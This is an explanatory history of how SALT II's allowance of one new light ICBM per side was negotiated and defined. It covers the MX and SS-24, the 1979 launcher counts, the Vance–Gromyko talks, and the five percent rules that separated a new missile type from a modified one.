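# How the SALT II one-new-ICBM allowance shaped the MX and SS-24 programs

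## What did SALT II limit, and which missiles did each side already have?

SALT II, the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, let each country flight-test and deploy only one new type of light intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The United States used its allowance for the MX, and the Soviet Union used its allowance for the RT-23, which the West called the SS-24. The limit did not necessarily slow either country, because a country that wanted only one new missile lost nothing under it, and both could keep improving the missiles they had already tested. How much they could improve them depended on what missiles they had in 1979 and which features the treaty restricted.

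### What an ICBM consists of

An ICBM is a land-based rocket that carries nuclear warheads between continents. The treaty covered those with a range above 5,500 kilometers, the shortest distance between the mainland borders of the two countries. The rocket has two or three stacked stages, each with its own engine and propellant. When a stage burns out, it drops away so that the next one doesn't have to push its weight. The propellant is either a liquid stored in tanks or a solid cast into the stage during manufacture.

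Minuteman III, the most numerous American ICBM of the time, weighed about 75,000 pounds at launch, of which some 65,000 were propellant, according to *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a RAND study for the Air Force (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975). Its three stages burned for roughly a minute each and lifted a payload of 2,065 pounds, less than three percent of the launch weight. About half of the payload was three reentry vehicles, the shells that carry the warheads back through the atmosphere. The rest was a small maneuvering stage called the bus (348 pounds empty, plus 257 pounds of its own propellant), 210 pounds of radar-confusing chaff and a 200-pound shroud.

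The treaty regulated missiles' launch-weight and throw-weight. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the device that aims and releases them, and penetration aids such as chaff and decoys. A missile can carry less payload over a longer range. Builder and his co-authors put Minuteman III's payload at 2,150 pounds for a range of 5,000 nautical miles and 1,760 pounds for 6,500.

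The bus lets a missile send its reentry vehicles to separate targets, which makes them MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. After the last main stage burns out, the bus aims at the first target and releases one reentry vehicle. It then fires its small engine to change course slightly, releases another toward a different target, and so on. The Minuteman III bus could burn for a total of 440 seconds and spread its reentry vehicles over an area of about 300 by 900 nautical miles. Some older missiles also carried three reentry vehicles but had no bus, so all three came down around a single target.

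MIRVs made striking first more advantageous. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each enemy missile destroyed in its silo, and so gains nothing by the exchange. If a missile carries ten warheads, it can destroy several enemy missiles, so the side that shoots first can gain an advantage. Throw-weight determines how many warheads a missile can carry and how large they can be. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's own history, Americans worried in the mid-1970s that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs and large throw-weights could wipe out the Minuteman force in a surprise attack.

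Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes the claim, current by the late 1970s, that the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own. The figure could assume ten warheads per missile, which gives 2,100 warheads, or two for nearly every one of the 1,054 American silos.

Such a calculation depends on more than warhead counts. Silos are hard targets, so accuracy matters heavily, and American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Analysts measure accuracy as the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads fall. American intelligence estimated this radius at 220 to 280 meters for the newest Soviet missiles, but Soviet documents that Podvig found in the archives give 350 to 400 meters. He estimates that the Soviet force only barely reached in 1991 the silo-killing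 capability that American intelligence had ascribed to it a decade earlier. The Americans who negotiated and debated SALT II did not know this, and they treated Soviet throw-weight as an immediate danger.

### The ceilings, and what they left open

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), capped each side's ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles at 2,400 in total, with a reduction to 2,250 during 1981. Inside that total sat three smaller ceilings:

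- 1,320 for missile launchers with MIRVs plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles
- 1,200 for missile launchers with MIRVs alone (air-launched ballistic missiles with MIRVs counted here too)
- 820 for ICBM launchers with MIRVs

On the day they signed SALT II, the two governments exchanged counts of their launchers and bombers, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces the figures. The United States declared 1,054 ICBM launchers, 656 submarine launchers and 573 heavy bombers, or 2,283 in all. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers, or 2,504 in all. To meet the limit of 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33.

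The ceiling on ICBMs with MIRVs, the most worrying category of weapon, was much looser. The United States had 550 such launchers and the Soviet Union 608, against a limit of 820. The Soviet Union had added 32 since the previous November and could add another 212. Any restraint on the missiles themselves therefore had to come from elsewhere in the treaty.

SALT II barred both sides from starting construction of additional fixed ICBM launchers. When a side modernized an existing silo, it could enlarge the internal volume by no more than 32 percent. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more reentry vehicles than the most it had carried in flight tests up to 1 May 1979. The treaty also banned new types of ICBM, except for one per side, which could carry at most ten reentry vehicles. A missile counted as new if it differed from every ICBM tested by that same date in its number of stages or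 propellant type, or by more than five percent in a listed dimension or weight. Within these limits, Article X allowed both sides to modernize and replace their existing weapons.

A separate protocol, due to expire at the end of 1981, barred both sides from deploying mobile ICBM launchers or flight-testing missiles from them. After that date, the treaty allowed mobile launchers for light ICBMs within its ceilings.

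The treaty was to run until 31 December 1985, but it never entered into force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, and the Senate never ratified it. According to FAS's account of the treaty's history, Carter announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982, President Reagan promised to do nothing to undercut the agreement on the same condition. The one-new-type allowance therefore rested on conditional political promises from both sides for most of the period in which the MX and the SS-24 took shape, until Reagan ended the U.S. commitment in 1986.

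### The missiles of 1979

The table shows each side's ICBMs when the treaty froze the list of existing types. The American numbers and payloads come from Builder and his co-authors, who give payloads for a range of 5,000 nautical miles. The Soviet numbers are for 1979 and come from Podvig, who took them from Vitalii Kataev's papers. O'Connor gives the Soviet stages and propellants in *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces* (2009).

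| Missile | Launchers | Stages and propellant | Reentry vehicles | Approximate throw-weight (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | |
| Titan II | 54 | two, liquid | 1 | 10,300 |
| Minuteman II | 450 | three, solid | 1 | 1,600 |
| Minuteman III | 550 | three, solid | 3 (tested with 7) | 2,150 |
| **Soviet Union** | | | | |
| SS-11 | 670 | two, liquid | 1, or 3 without separate targeting | no more than the SS-19 |
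| SS-13 (RT-2) | 60 | three, solid | 1 | no more than the SS-19 |
| SS-17 | 150 | two, liquid | up to 4 | no more than the SS-19 |
| SS-18 | 248 | two, liquid | up to 10 | 15,000–20,000 |
| SS-19 | 210 | two, liquid | up to 6 | 7,000 |

In the Soviet column, the SS-11 figure includes 90 silos under reconstruction. The SS-17 figure is partly inferred. It combines 120 missiles of the original version with the 30 launchers needed to bring Podvig's numbers up to his total for the year. The result agrees with the 150 that *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran 1997) gives for the missile at full deployment. Adding 60 former SS-9 silos, also under reconstruction, brings the list to 1,398, the number the Soviet Union declared. The three types with MIRVs total 608, which also matches the Soviet declaration.

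The Soviet throw-weights are much less certain. P. J. Friel, writing during the negotiations, gave 7,000 pounds and 15,000 to 20,000 pounds for the "key Soviet missiles" without naming them. The table assigns these figures to the SS-19 and the SS-18 respectively, because they fit those missiles. Western estimates of Soviet missiles also differed a good deal. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, an American study of the period, drew on sources that made contradictory assumptions about them.

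Even at the low end of Friel's range for the SS-18, the Soviet SS-18s and SS-19s alone could throw about 5.2 million pounds, compared with about 2.5 million for the whole American ICBM force. Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and then broke with the treaty, put the overall Soviet advantage at three and a half to one, which looks plausible once the other three Soviet ICBM types are included. The advantage in warheads was smaller. With three reentry vehicles on each Minuteman III, the American ICBM force carried about 2,150 warheads, while Podvig puts the Soviet force at more than 3,000.

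All but 54 of the American ICBMs burned solid propellant, while all but 60 of the Soviet ones burned liquid. The Soviet exception, the SS-13, was a marginal missile. According to O'Connor, its program ran late and lost out to the SS-11, which did the same job at a fraction of the cost. In 1979 the Soviet Union had no solid-propellant ICBM with MIRVs, and the United States had no modern ICBM close in size to the SS-18 or even the SS-19.

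### Why the SS-19 marked the top of "light"

The one new type of ICBM had to be light. Article II defines a heavy ICBM as one whose launch-weight or throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed when the treaty was signed, and it gives no figure in pounds. The definition is circular on paper, because one has to know which missiles are light before finding the heaviest of them. In practice, the Soviet force fell into two families. The SS-18 replaced the SS-9, the large missile of the 1960s, and the SS-17 and SS-19 replaced the small SS-11.

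The SS-19 was the larger of those two replacements. O'Connor recounts that the Soviet government asked two rival design bureaus for a successor to the SS-11 that would fit into the existing SS-11 silos. The SS-17 did fit. The SS-19 did not, and needed a new silo, but the government put both into service. A missile that had outgrown its own specification thereby became the yardstick for both countries. (Titan II could throw more than the SS-19, but it had been in service since 1963, and the treaty put ICBMs deployed before 1964 in a separate class of older types.)

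This limit was generous to the United States. It allowed a new missile as much throw-weight as the SS-19, more than three times the roughly one ton that a limit based on Minuteman III would have allowed. The Soviet Union gained less because it already had missiles of that size, but it kept its heavy missiles. It could finish putting SS-18s into all 308 of its heavy silos, while the United States had no heavy missile and could not build one. The Soviet Union could not replace the SS-18 with a new type, so any successor had to be similar enough to count as a permitted modification.

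### How each side watched the other

The treaty gave neither side the right to send inspectors, so each had to rely on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which the treaty called "national technical means." In Article XV, both sides promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately conceal things to hinder it.

Satellites can count silos and measure the length and diameter of a missile in the open, but they cannot weigh it. The best evidence for launch-weight and throw-weight came from flight tests, in which a missile radios measurements of its performance to engineers on the ground. The other side can intercept this telemetry, and its analysts can infer these weights from quantities such as acceleration.

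That made encryption contentious. The two governments agreed as a compromise that each could encode its telemetry, except where doing so "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty." They did not list the measurements that had to stay readable, so each side made the first judgment about what the other needed to know.

Some rules served only to make compliance easier to verify. Once a side had tested a missile type with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it carried. The Soviet Union also agreed to give up the SS-16. According to FAS, the SS-16 appeared to share many components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not limit, and the United States feared it could not tell the two apart once they were deployed.

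Questions about compliance went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the two governments had set up in December 1972. There they were to update their declared numbers, notify each other of weapons they had dismantled or converted, and raise any ambiguous behavior by the other side. Either side could also object there if it thought that a missile the other called modified was really a new one. The commission had no neutral members and no power to rule, so a complaint could be resolved only if both governments agreed.

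## Why did the two sides settle on one new ICBM each?

Each government wanted to protect one new ICBM. For the United States it was the MX, which would carry MIRVs, and for the Soviet Union it was a single-warhead missile to succeed the SS-11. The negotiators considered several other rules, but each would have stopped or delayed at least one of these missiles. Allowing each side one new type, with or without MIRVs, let both programs continue.

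The two sides took more than a year to agree on one new ICBM each. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published many of the American notes, telegrams and memoranda from the talks, and these make American aims fairly clear. Soviet aims are harder to judge, because the only evidence of them in these records is what the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and his colleagues told the Americans.

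### The American proposal to ban every new ICBM

When President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on an outline for SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974, they foresaw limits on deploying new types of weapon, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Carter took office in 1977 wanting lower ceilings than theirs. In March he sent his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow with two proposals. Carter described one as confirming the Vladivostok terms and leaving cruise missiles and the new Soviet Backfire bomber for later talks. The other called for substantial reductions. David Aaron, who helped draft the proposals at the White House, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with David Aaron* (1986) that he and Defense Secretary Harold Brown had felt strongly about the heavy Soviet missiles.

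Moscow rejected both proposals. The more ambitious one included a limit of 550 ICBMs with MIRVs, according to a declassified American memorandum at the National Security Archive. The United States had exactly 550 and could have kept them all, but the Soviet Union would have had to stop short of the 608 it reached by 1979. In May, Gromyko complained that the proposals would have benefited "the United States only," according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that month's meetings in Geneva. There, the two sides agreed to work on a treaty lasting until 1985 and a protocol that would expire sooner. Washington wanted to put a ban on new ICBMs in the protocol, where it would have lasted only about three years.

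A ban on new ICBMs needed a definition of "new." At a July meeting, the cabinet-level committee that handled SALT chose one that the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* calls "highly restrictive." Under it, a new booster or a change in the payload or guidance system would make a missile a new type. The Soviet Union was prepared to ban only new ICBMs with MIRVs. In August, Carter told Mondale, Vance and Brown to keep pressing for a ban on testing all new ICBMs (*Memorandum From President Carter to Vice President Mondale, Secretary of State Vance*).

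Carter took this up with Gromyko at the White House in late September. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he argued that a ban on MIRVed missiles alone would be easy to get around. A country could test a new rocket with one warhead and later fit it with MIRVs already tested on something else. Gromyko replied that he had always understood that the United States could tell single-warhead missiles from MIRVed ones through monitoring, and he asked since when it had been "a technically underdeveloped country." This didn't really address Carter's concern that a missile might be fitted with MIRVs after its tests.

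Carter also suggested that if the Soviet Union named specific missiles it was already working on, he might exempt them from the ban, provided that the United States could do the same. He still preferred to stop all new ICBMs, but from then on the two sides argued mainly about which missiles to exempt.

### The single-warhead exception

By January 1978, American officials were considering an exemption for one new ICBM with a single warhead. Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* mentions possibly linking the exemption to the unresolved dispute over the overall ceilings.

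The Soviet Union had a practical reason to want an exception for a new single-warhead ICBM. It had 1,398 ICBM launchers in 1979, and the treaty would let only 820 of them hold missiles with MIRVs. Any of the other 578 that it kept had to hold missiles without MIRVs, and most of those launchers held the SS-11, which dated from the 1960s. The exception would let Moscow replace the SS-11. It was worthless to Washington, which had no program for a single-warhead ICBM and said it did not need one.

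Vance went to Moscow in April and proposed that each side decide for itself whether its exempted missile would have MIRVs. In *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, he reported that Gromyko, at a private meeting on 20 April, "tentatively agreed that the excepted ICBM would be either MIRVed or not." Vance also wanted the ban on other new types to run through 1985, and Gromyko said he would have to consult his colleagues.

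The next morning Gromyko accepted the longer ban, but only if the exempted missile had a single warhead. The telegrams don't include a reason for the change. Gromyko may have gone further than his colleagues would allow, or Vance may have read too much into his first answer. Gromyko was clearly anxious about it afterward. According to Vance, he warned that Moscow would publicly correct any American press report that treated the matter as settled, and he singled out the discussion of the new ICBM. Vance urged Washington to say only that the talks had made some progress.

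Gromyko was blunter in New York on 25 May. He told Vance there would be no agreement unless the two sides settled the question on the Soviet basis. According to the Office of the Historian's record, he said that this was not a bargaining point, and that under the American plan the two countries would be in "entirely different situations" in terms of security. He did not explain why, but the most likely reason is that a new American missile with MIRVs would threaten Soviet silos, and silo-based missiles made up more than half of the Soviet Union's combined total of launchers and bombers. Vance answered that Washington had already made a major move by accepting any exemption, and that each side must be free to choose.

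### The total ban that Moscow offered

That spring the Soviets also proposed a ban on new ICBMs through 1985, with no exceptions. It closely resembled Carter's 1977 proposal but would have lasted years longer, into the period when the United States expected to need the MX.

Even so, the White House did not dismiss it. In June, Brzezinski told Carter that the answer depended on how the United States could protect its existing missiles. Under one idea, called "multiple aim points" (MAP), the Air Force would build many more silos or shelters than it had missiles and move the missiles among them, so that an attacker would not know which to hit. But the Soviet Union might not be able to count the missiles either. If MAP proved verifiable for Minuteman, Brzezinski wrote, the United States could accept the total ban, hold the MX as an option for after 1985, and give the planned Trident II submarine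 missile whatever ability to destroy silos it needed. If MAP did not work, the United States would have to keep open the option of an MX before 1985.

Carter underlined the word "if" twice and wrote "true" in the margin. He had already noted that he preferred a limit that permitted the MX. Brzezinski advised keeping to the existing position until the analysis was further along, and Vance had not accepted the offer when he left for Geneva in July. The American commitment to the MX was real but not absolute, since a verifiable way of hiding Minuteman might have led to a treaty that allowed no new ICBMs.

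### Geneva, 12–13 July 1978

Vance opened the July talks with a long statement on new missiles, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meetings prints in full. He reviewed the two alternatives Washington had offered and the three Moscow had offered, then made a new proposal. The table lists these proposals, with Gromyko's reply that afternoon. It also covers submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), because both sides were trying to settle the ICBM and SLBM questions together.

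| Proposal | Lasting through | New ICBM types for each side | New SLBM types |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, first | 1980 | none | none beyond Trident I and the SS-N-18 |
| American, second | 1985 | one, with or without MIRVs | one each: Trident II and Typhoon |
| Soviet, first | the protocol period | one, single warhead only | Trident I and Typhoon only |
| Soviet, second | 1985 | one, single warhead only | Trident I and Typhoon only |
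| Soviet, third | 1985 | none | Trident I and Typhoon only |
| Vance's compromise | 1985 | one to flight-test, none to deploy | one each: Trident II and Typhoon |
| Gromyko's counter-offer | 1985 | one, with or without MIRVs | no limit |

Vance objected that the Soviet proposals on submarine missiles paired the wrong ones. The American Trident I and the Soviet SS-N-18 were already in flight tests, so he wanted to treat both as existing types. Neither the Soviet Typhoon nor the American Trident II had flown, so he considered them the proper match.

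He said that a single-warhead exception through 1985 would leave the United States with no new ICBM for the whole life of the treaty while the Soviet Union deployed one. He added that the United States had deployed no new ICBM since Minuteman III, almost a decade earlier, while the Soviet Union had deployed several, most of them far larger and equipped with MIRVs.

Vance proposed letting each side flight-test one new ICBM, with or without MIRVs, but not deploy it before the end of 1985. He presented this as a compromise that gave both sides what they wanted. Moscow had proposed banning new ICBMs through 1985, and under his offer none would enter service before then. Brzezinski had set out the conditions in Vance's instructions. Moscow had to accept the American definition of a new type, limits on reentry vehicles and one of the American proposals on submarine missiles. It also had to drop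 its demand to limit how many air-launched cruise missiles each bomber could carry. Vance could offer to settle for fewer promises about the Backfire bomber only if Moscow accepted this whole package on new types.

Gromyko called the compromise a ruse to let the United States continue its own programs and block Soviet ones. His objection had some merit, though it is hard to say how much. The plan would have let the United States fully develop the MX and deploy it as soon as the treaty expired. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1978), reporting on the talks, wrote that the United States wanted to keep the option of deploying the MX in the early 1980s. On that schedule, waiting until 1986 was a real sacrifice. But the MX did not enter service until December 1986, so the restriction would not have delayed it.

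That afternoon Gromyko made his own offer. He asked whether Washington would accept the Soviet position on all the other open questions if Moscow agreed to let each side test and deploy one new ICBM through 1985, with or without MIRVs, and to put no limits on new types of SLBM.

Vance did not know what "all the other open questions" covered, and he spent part of the next day finding out. Gromyko narrowed it to three:

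- how many cruise missiles a bomber could carry, which Moscow wanted to limit and Washington did not
- how soon each side had to reduce its forces to 2,250, which mattered more to the Soviet Union because it had far more to dismantle
- the Backfire, which Moscow refused to count as a strategic weapon

He said he could not retreat on the first or the third, but he sounded somewhat more flexible about the timing of reductions. He left the definition of a new type to the permanent delegations in Geneva.

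Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, mentioned in a side conversation that the Soviet delegation had brought its offer to Geneva and had not studied the new American proposal in much detail. If so, Gromyko was trying to get something in return for accepting the free choice of warheads he had refused in April and May, rather than answering the test-but-not-deploy plan.

The Soviet single-warhead missile was permitted under either version of the exception, so the only other effect of insisting on a single warhead was to stop the MX. By July, Moscow was willing to trade that for concessions elsewhere. It was also keeping its own options open, and it later used the allowance for the SS-24, a missile with MIRVs.

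### Filling in the terms

By September the Americans had dropped the idea of testing without deploying. After a National Security Council meeting on 2 September, Carter approved a package under which each side could test and deploy one new ICBM. According to Brzezinski's summary, the missile had to be light and could carry at most ten reentry vehicles. The number of reentry vehicles on existing ICBMs would not change. When Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator, took the package to Moscow a few days later, he explained that the limits on modifying existing missiles would not apply to the exempted one. According to Warnke's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Gromyko warned him not to think that Soviet acceptance was "in our pocket."

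Later that month Gromyko proposed limiting the new ICBM to six reentry vehicles. The American package had left the SS-18 with ten reentry vehicles and the SS-19 with six, so under his proposal the Soviet Union would have kept a ten-warhead missile while the United States could not build one. Brzezinski reported on 29 September that American officials opposed the idea for this reason. The final treaty allowed ten on the new ICBM.

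Washington gave some ground on Gromyko's other demands. Officials recommended accepting his end-of-1981 date for completing the reductions if the surplus weapons were unusable six months earlier. They were also considering a statement that the United States did not plan to put more than 20 cruise missiles on a bomber. The Backfire bomber stayed outside the ceilings.

General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the new-missile rule would achieve much. At the 2 September meeting he told Carter that SALT would "provide few restraints on either side," according to the Office of the Historian's notes. He expected the Soviet programs to go ahead as modifications of existing missiles, in addition to the one new missile the exemption allowed. But he thought the United States would be more restrained in practice, because it had yet to start its programs and new ones are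 politically hard to get approved. He was arguing for a tougher line on the Backfire at the time, and he admitted that his description was "probably too bleak."

The remaining issues took until the following spring. In his memoir *Hard Choices*, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *July–December 1978*, Vance wrote that he went to Moscow in October and told Gromyko bluntly that the Soviets had missed a chance to conclude the treaty. The two met again in December and still did not finish. Time's *Carter’s China deal may cause more trouble than he expected* reported one theory in Washington that Brezhnev was angry about American relations with China and wanted to delay a summit with Carter.

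### How different is a new missile?

An allowance of one new ICBM means little if a country can call its second one a modification. Jones complained about this loophole, and the negotiators argued about the definition of a "new" ICBM almost to the end of the talks.

The Americans started from the strict definition of 1977, which counted a missile as new if it had a new guidance system, and gradually retreated from it. Vance gave Gromyko a revised version in April 1978. In July Vance said that the United States had made "a major move in the direction of the Soviet side," though it still wanted limits on changes to individual stages and the bus. By September, Carter had approved the Soviet definition as a fallback. Brown told him at the 2 September meeting that the main advantage of the American definition was "an extra handle" on the number of reentry vehicles, which the package also limited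 directly. At the end of the month Brzezinski reported that Gromyko had been flexible on the definition and that the delegations could settle it quickly.

Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* describes a disagreement, still open nearly two years after the treaty was outlined, over how much a missile's size could change before it counted as a new type. The United States wanted a limit of five percent in either direction. The Soviet Union seemed willing to accept five percent for increases but wanted to allow reductions of up to 12 percent. For a missile with the launch weight of Minuteman III, about 75,000 pounds, the American limit would allow a reduction of 3,750 pounds and the Soviet limit 9,000.

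The United States objected to a generous allowance for shrinking existing missiles. It argued that size is a poor guide to danger when technology is improving, because a new light missile with smaller and better components could be deadlier than the large old one it replaced. Such an allowance would also have made it easier to present a newly designed missile as a modification. The treaty's five percent rule covered decreases as well as increases, so the American position largely prevailed on this point.

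### Why submarine missiles escaped

The final treaty did not ban or limit new types of SLBM. Washington had originally wanted a ban, and in November 1977 Brzezinski instructed the American delegation to seek one that exempted only Trident I and the SS-N-18. But if Moscow insisted on an exemption for the Typhoon, the United States preferred no limits at all. It did not want the Soviet Union to be allowed an untested new missile if the United States had no equivalent right.

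In Geneva, Vance tried to solve this by exempting Trident II as well. Gromyko's counter-offer left both sides free to build any SLBMs they liked, so they no longer needed to match missiles. In their September package, the Americans accepted this and asked only for a limit on reentry vehicles per missile. The treaty set that limit at 14, the most either side had tested on an SLBM.

This left a large loophole in the ICBM rule, because a country that had used up its one new ICBM could put its next missile in a submarine. Brzezinski had suggested in June that Trident II could destroy silos in place of the MX, and even that the United States could design it for later conversion into an MX.

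## How did the treaty tell a new ICBM from a modified one?

An ICBM counted as a new type if it differed from every ICBM flown by 1 May 1979 in number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than five percent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. A missile that stayed within these limits was a permitted modification, even if its designers had made extensive changes inside it.

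Article IV, paragraph 9, of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) bans new types of ICBMs. The definition of a new type comes from the agreed statements and common understandings that Carter and Brezhnev signed alongside the articles.

The United States had reason to want this detail because SALT I, the 1972 agreement, had restricted heavy ICBMs without defining them. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) recounts that the United States said it would treat any missile larger than 70 cubic meters as heavy. The Soviet Union never agreed to this limit, and it then began replacing the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic meters, with the SS-19, which had about 100. The United States complained, but the Soviet Union had broken no agreed rule.

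### The six features

Read naturally, the definition required a modified missile to match a single existing type in all six features, so a country could not call a missile modified because it matched one old type in length and another in throw-weight.

The treaty classed propellant only as liquid or solid. A more energetic solid propellant could replace an older one, but replacing a liquid stage with a solid one made the missile new. The treaty measured length and diameter for the whole missile, so engineers could lengthen one stage and shorten another.

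A missile that grew by five percent in both length and diameter would gain nearly 16 percent in volume, because volume depends on length times the square of the diameter (1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.158). But its launch-weight could rise by only five percent, so it could not fill all of that space with propellant. For most designs, the weight limit would probably have restricted designers more than the size limits.

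A small rocket that aims a single reentry vehicle can look much like an extra stage, so the two governments counted such a device toward throw-weight only if it could add no more than 1,000 meters per second to the reentry vehicle's speed. They counted a bus that aimed several reentry vehicles regardless of its power.

Other rules removed the upward tolerance on weight for the two largest Soviet missiles, so only smaller missiles had real room to gain weight. Paragraph 7 banned any ICBM heavier than the heaviest one already deployed, which was the SS-18. A common understanding in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* identifies the SS-19 as the heaviest light ICBM in both launch-weight and throw-weight. Read literally, this would have made a heavier SS-19 a heavy ICBM, and neither side could convert a light missile's silo to hold a heavy one.

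The treaty gives no length or weight for any missile, and the two governments' shared record of launchers and bombers had no category for missile measurements. So each side had to estimate the baseline measurements of the other's missiles, though it knew its own exactly.

### Why the baseline had a fixed date

The treaty compared every version of a missile with what had flown by 1 May 1979. Under the five percent limit, a missile with Minuteman III's launch-weight of 75,000 pounds could therefore never exceed 78,750 pounds. If each version had instead been compared with the one before it, the missile could have grown to 95,700 pounds in five steps and roughly 156,000 in fifteen.

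Two permitted versions could differ from each other by more than five percent. If one was five percent lighter than the baseline and another five percent heavier, the second would weigh about 10.5 percent more than the first.

The 1 May cutoff fell seven weeks before the signing, so neither side could add to the list of existing types with a last-minute flight. A missile still being designed or built on that date counted as new once it flew.

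### The new missile's own baseline

The one new type had no tested values in 1979, so the treaty let each side establish them during flight tests. The first launch fixed the number of stages and the propellant in each stage. The four measurements could change until the twenty-fifth launch or the last launch before deployment began, whichever came first. After that, they had to stay within five percent of their values at that launch.

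The treaty needed both cut-offs. If only deployment had counted, a country could have tested a missile for as long as it liked before its baseline was set. Without the deployment cut-off, it could have deployed the missile after ten flights and kept redesigning it for another fifteen.

A country might also have tried to inflate the baseline by flying one unusually large missile at the end of the series. To prevent this, the treaty allowed each of the four measurements to vary by no more than ten percent across the last twelve launches before the cut-off (launches 14 to 25 in a full series of 25). If the lowest throw-weight among them was 6,000 pounds, the highest could be 6,600. Even if 6,600 pounds became the baseline, the throw-weight of later missiles could not exceed 6,930 pounds.

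This band did not apply to the first thirteen launches of a full series. A country could use those launches to test quite different designs, as long as all were light ICBMs with the same number of stages and the same propellants.

Each side had to notify the other promptly of the dates of a missile's first launch and of the launch that set its baseline. If the missile had MIRVs, that side also had to designate it as its one new type in the Standing Consultative Commission when it first flew. From the required notices, the other side knew which flights to watch most closely, but the notices included no measurements, so it had to work out the missile's size and weight for itself.

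### Flying with a lighter load

A strict five percent rule would have turned some harmless changes into violations. Minuteman III carried three reentry vehicles weighing about 350 pounds each. Removing one would have cut the missile's throw-weight by nearly a fifth, so it would have counted as a new type.

The treaty let a missile's weight fall by more than five percent if it carried fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids than the most its type had carried in tests. A cut in propellant, including propellant for the bus, qualified only if the missile also carried fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids. The whole decrease in weight had to come from the missing reentry vehicles, penetration aids and propellant, so a country could not use the removal of one reentry vehicle to justify a much lighter engine or a redesigned bus. The limits on length and diameter still applied.

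The same exception covered the one new type, except that the comparison was with the most it had carried in its own tests.

### Limits on reentry vehicles

Paragraphs 10 and 11 limited the number of reentry vehicles, which is not one of the six features. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more than it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979. That limit was seven for Minuteman III, but the United States had never deployed the missile with more than three and promised not to test or deploy it with more than three while the treaty lasted.

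The one new type could carry no more than ten warheads, and no more than the most it had carried in tests up to the launch that set its baseline. A country that had tested its new missile with only eight by then could not later raise the number to ten.

To enforce these limits, the treaty counted simulated releases of reentry vehicles as well as real ones. An SS-18 bus could therefore make no more than ten release maneuvers in total. Maneuvers to release penetration aids were exempt, but they had to differ from those for reentry vehicles. Counting only the reentry vehicles that came down would not have been enough, because a bus can turn toward an extra aim point and go through the whole maneuver without releasing anything.

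Lighter reentry vehicles were also a concern, because they leave room for more of them. For types that had flown by 1 May 1979, the treaty set three minimum weights:

- On a missile with several reentry vehicles, none could weigh less than the lightest that its type had carried in tests.
- On a missile with one reentry vehicle and no device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle could not weigh less than the lightest one on any of that country's tested ICBMs with MIRVs.
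- On a missile with one reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight.

The half-of-throw-weight rule made it harder to test a missile with one warhead and fit it with MIRVs later, which Carter had worried about in his 1977 meeting with Gromyko. Suppose a missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 pounds and a single reentry vehicle of 500. The other 1,500 pounds could include a bus and room for more reentry vehicles. If the reentry vehicle has to weigh at least 1,000 pounds, a second of the same weight would use up all the throw-weight and leave nothing for the bus. The country could still design smaller reentry vehicles, but it would want to flight-test them together, and a test with two would exceed the limit on the number of reentry vehicles.

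None of these minimum weights applied to the one new type, so a country could give it reentry vehicles as light as its engineers could make them.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has a three-stage solid-propellant missile that it flew many times before 1 May 1979. The missile carries four reentry vehicles of 400 pounds each, a 1,000-pound bus and 400 pounds of penetration aids, for a throw-weight of 3,000 pounds. The table compares three changed versions with the original. All three keep the same stages and type of propellant.

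| | Original | Permitted range | With 430-pound reentry vehicles | With 445-pound reentry vehicles | With two reentry vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (feet) | 60 | 57–63 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Largest diameter (inches) | 80 | 76–84 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Launch-weight (pounds) | 100,000 | 95,000–105,000 | 104,000 | 104,060 | 93,200 |
| Throw-weight (pounds) | 3,000 | 2,850–3,150 | 3,120 | 3,180 | 2,200 |
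| Reentry vehicles | 4 | up to 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Result | | | permitted modification | new type | permitted by the exception |

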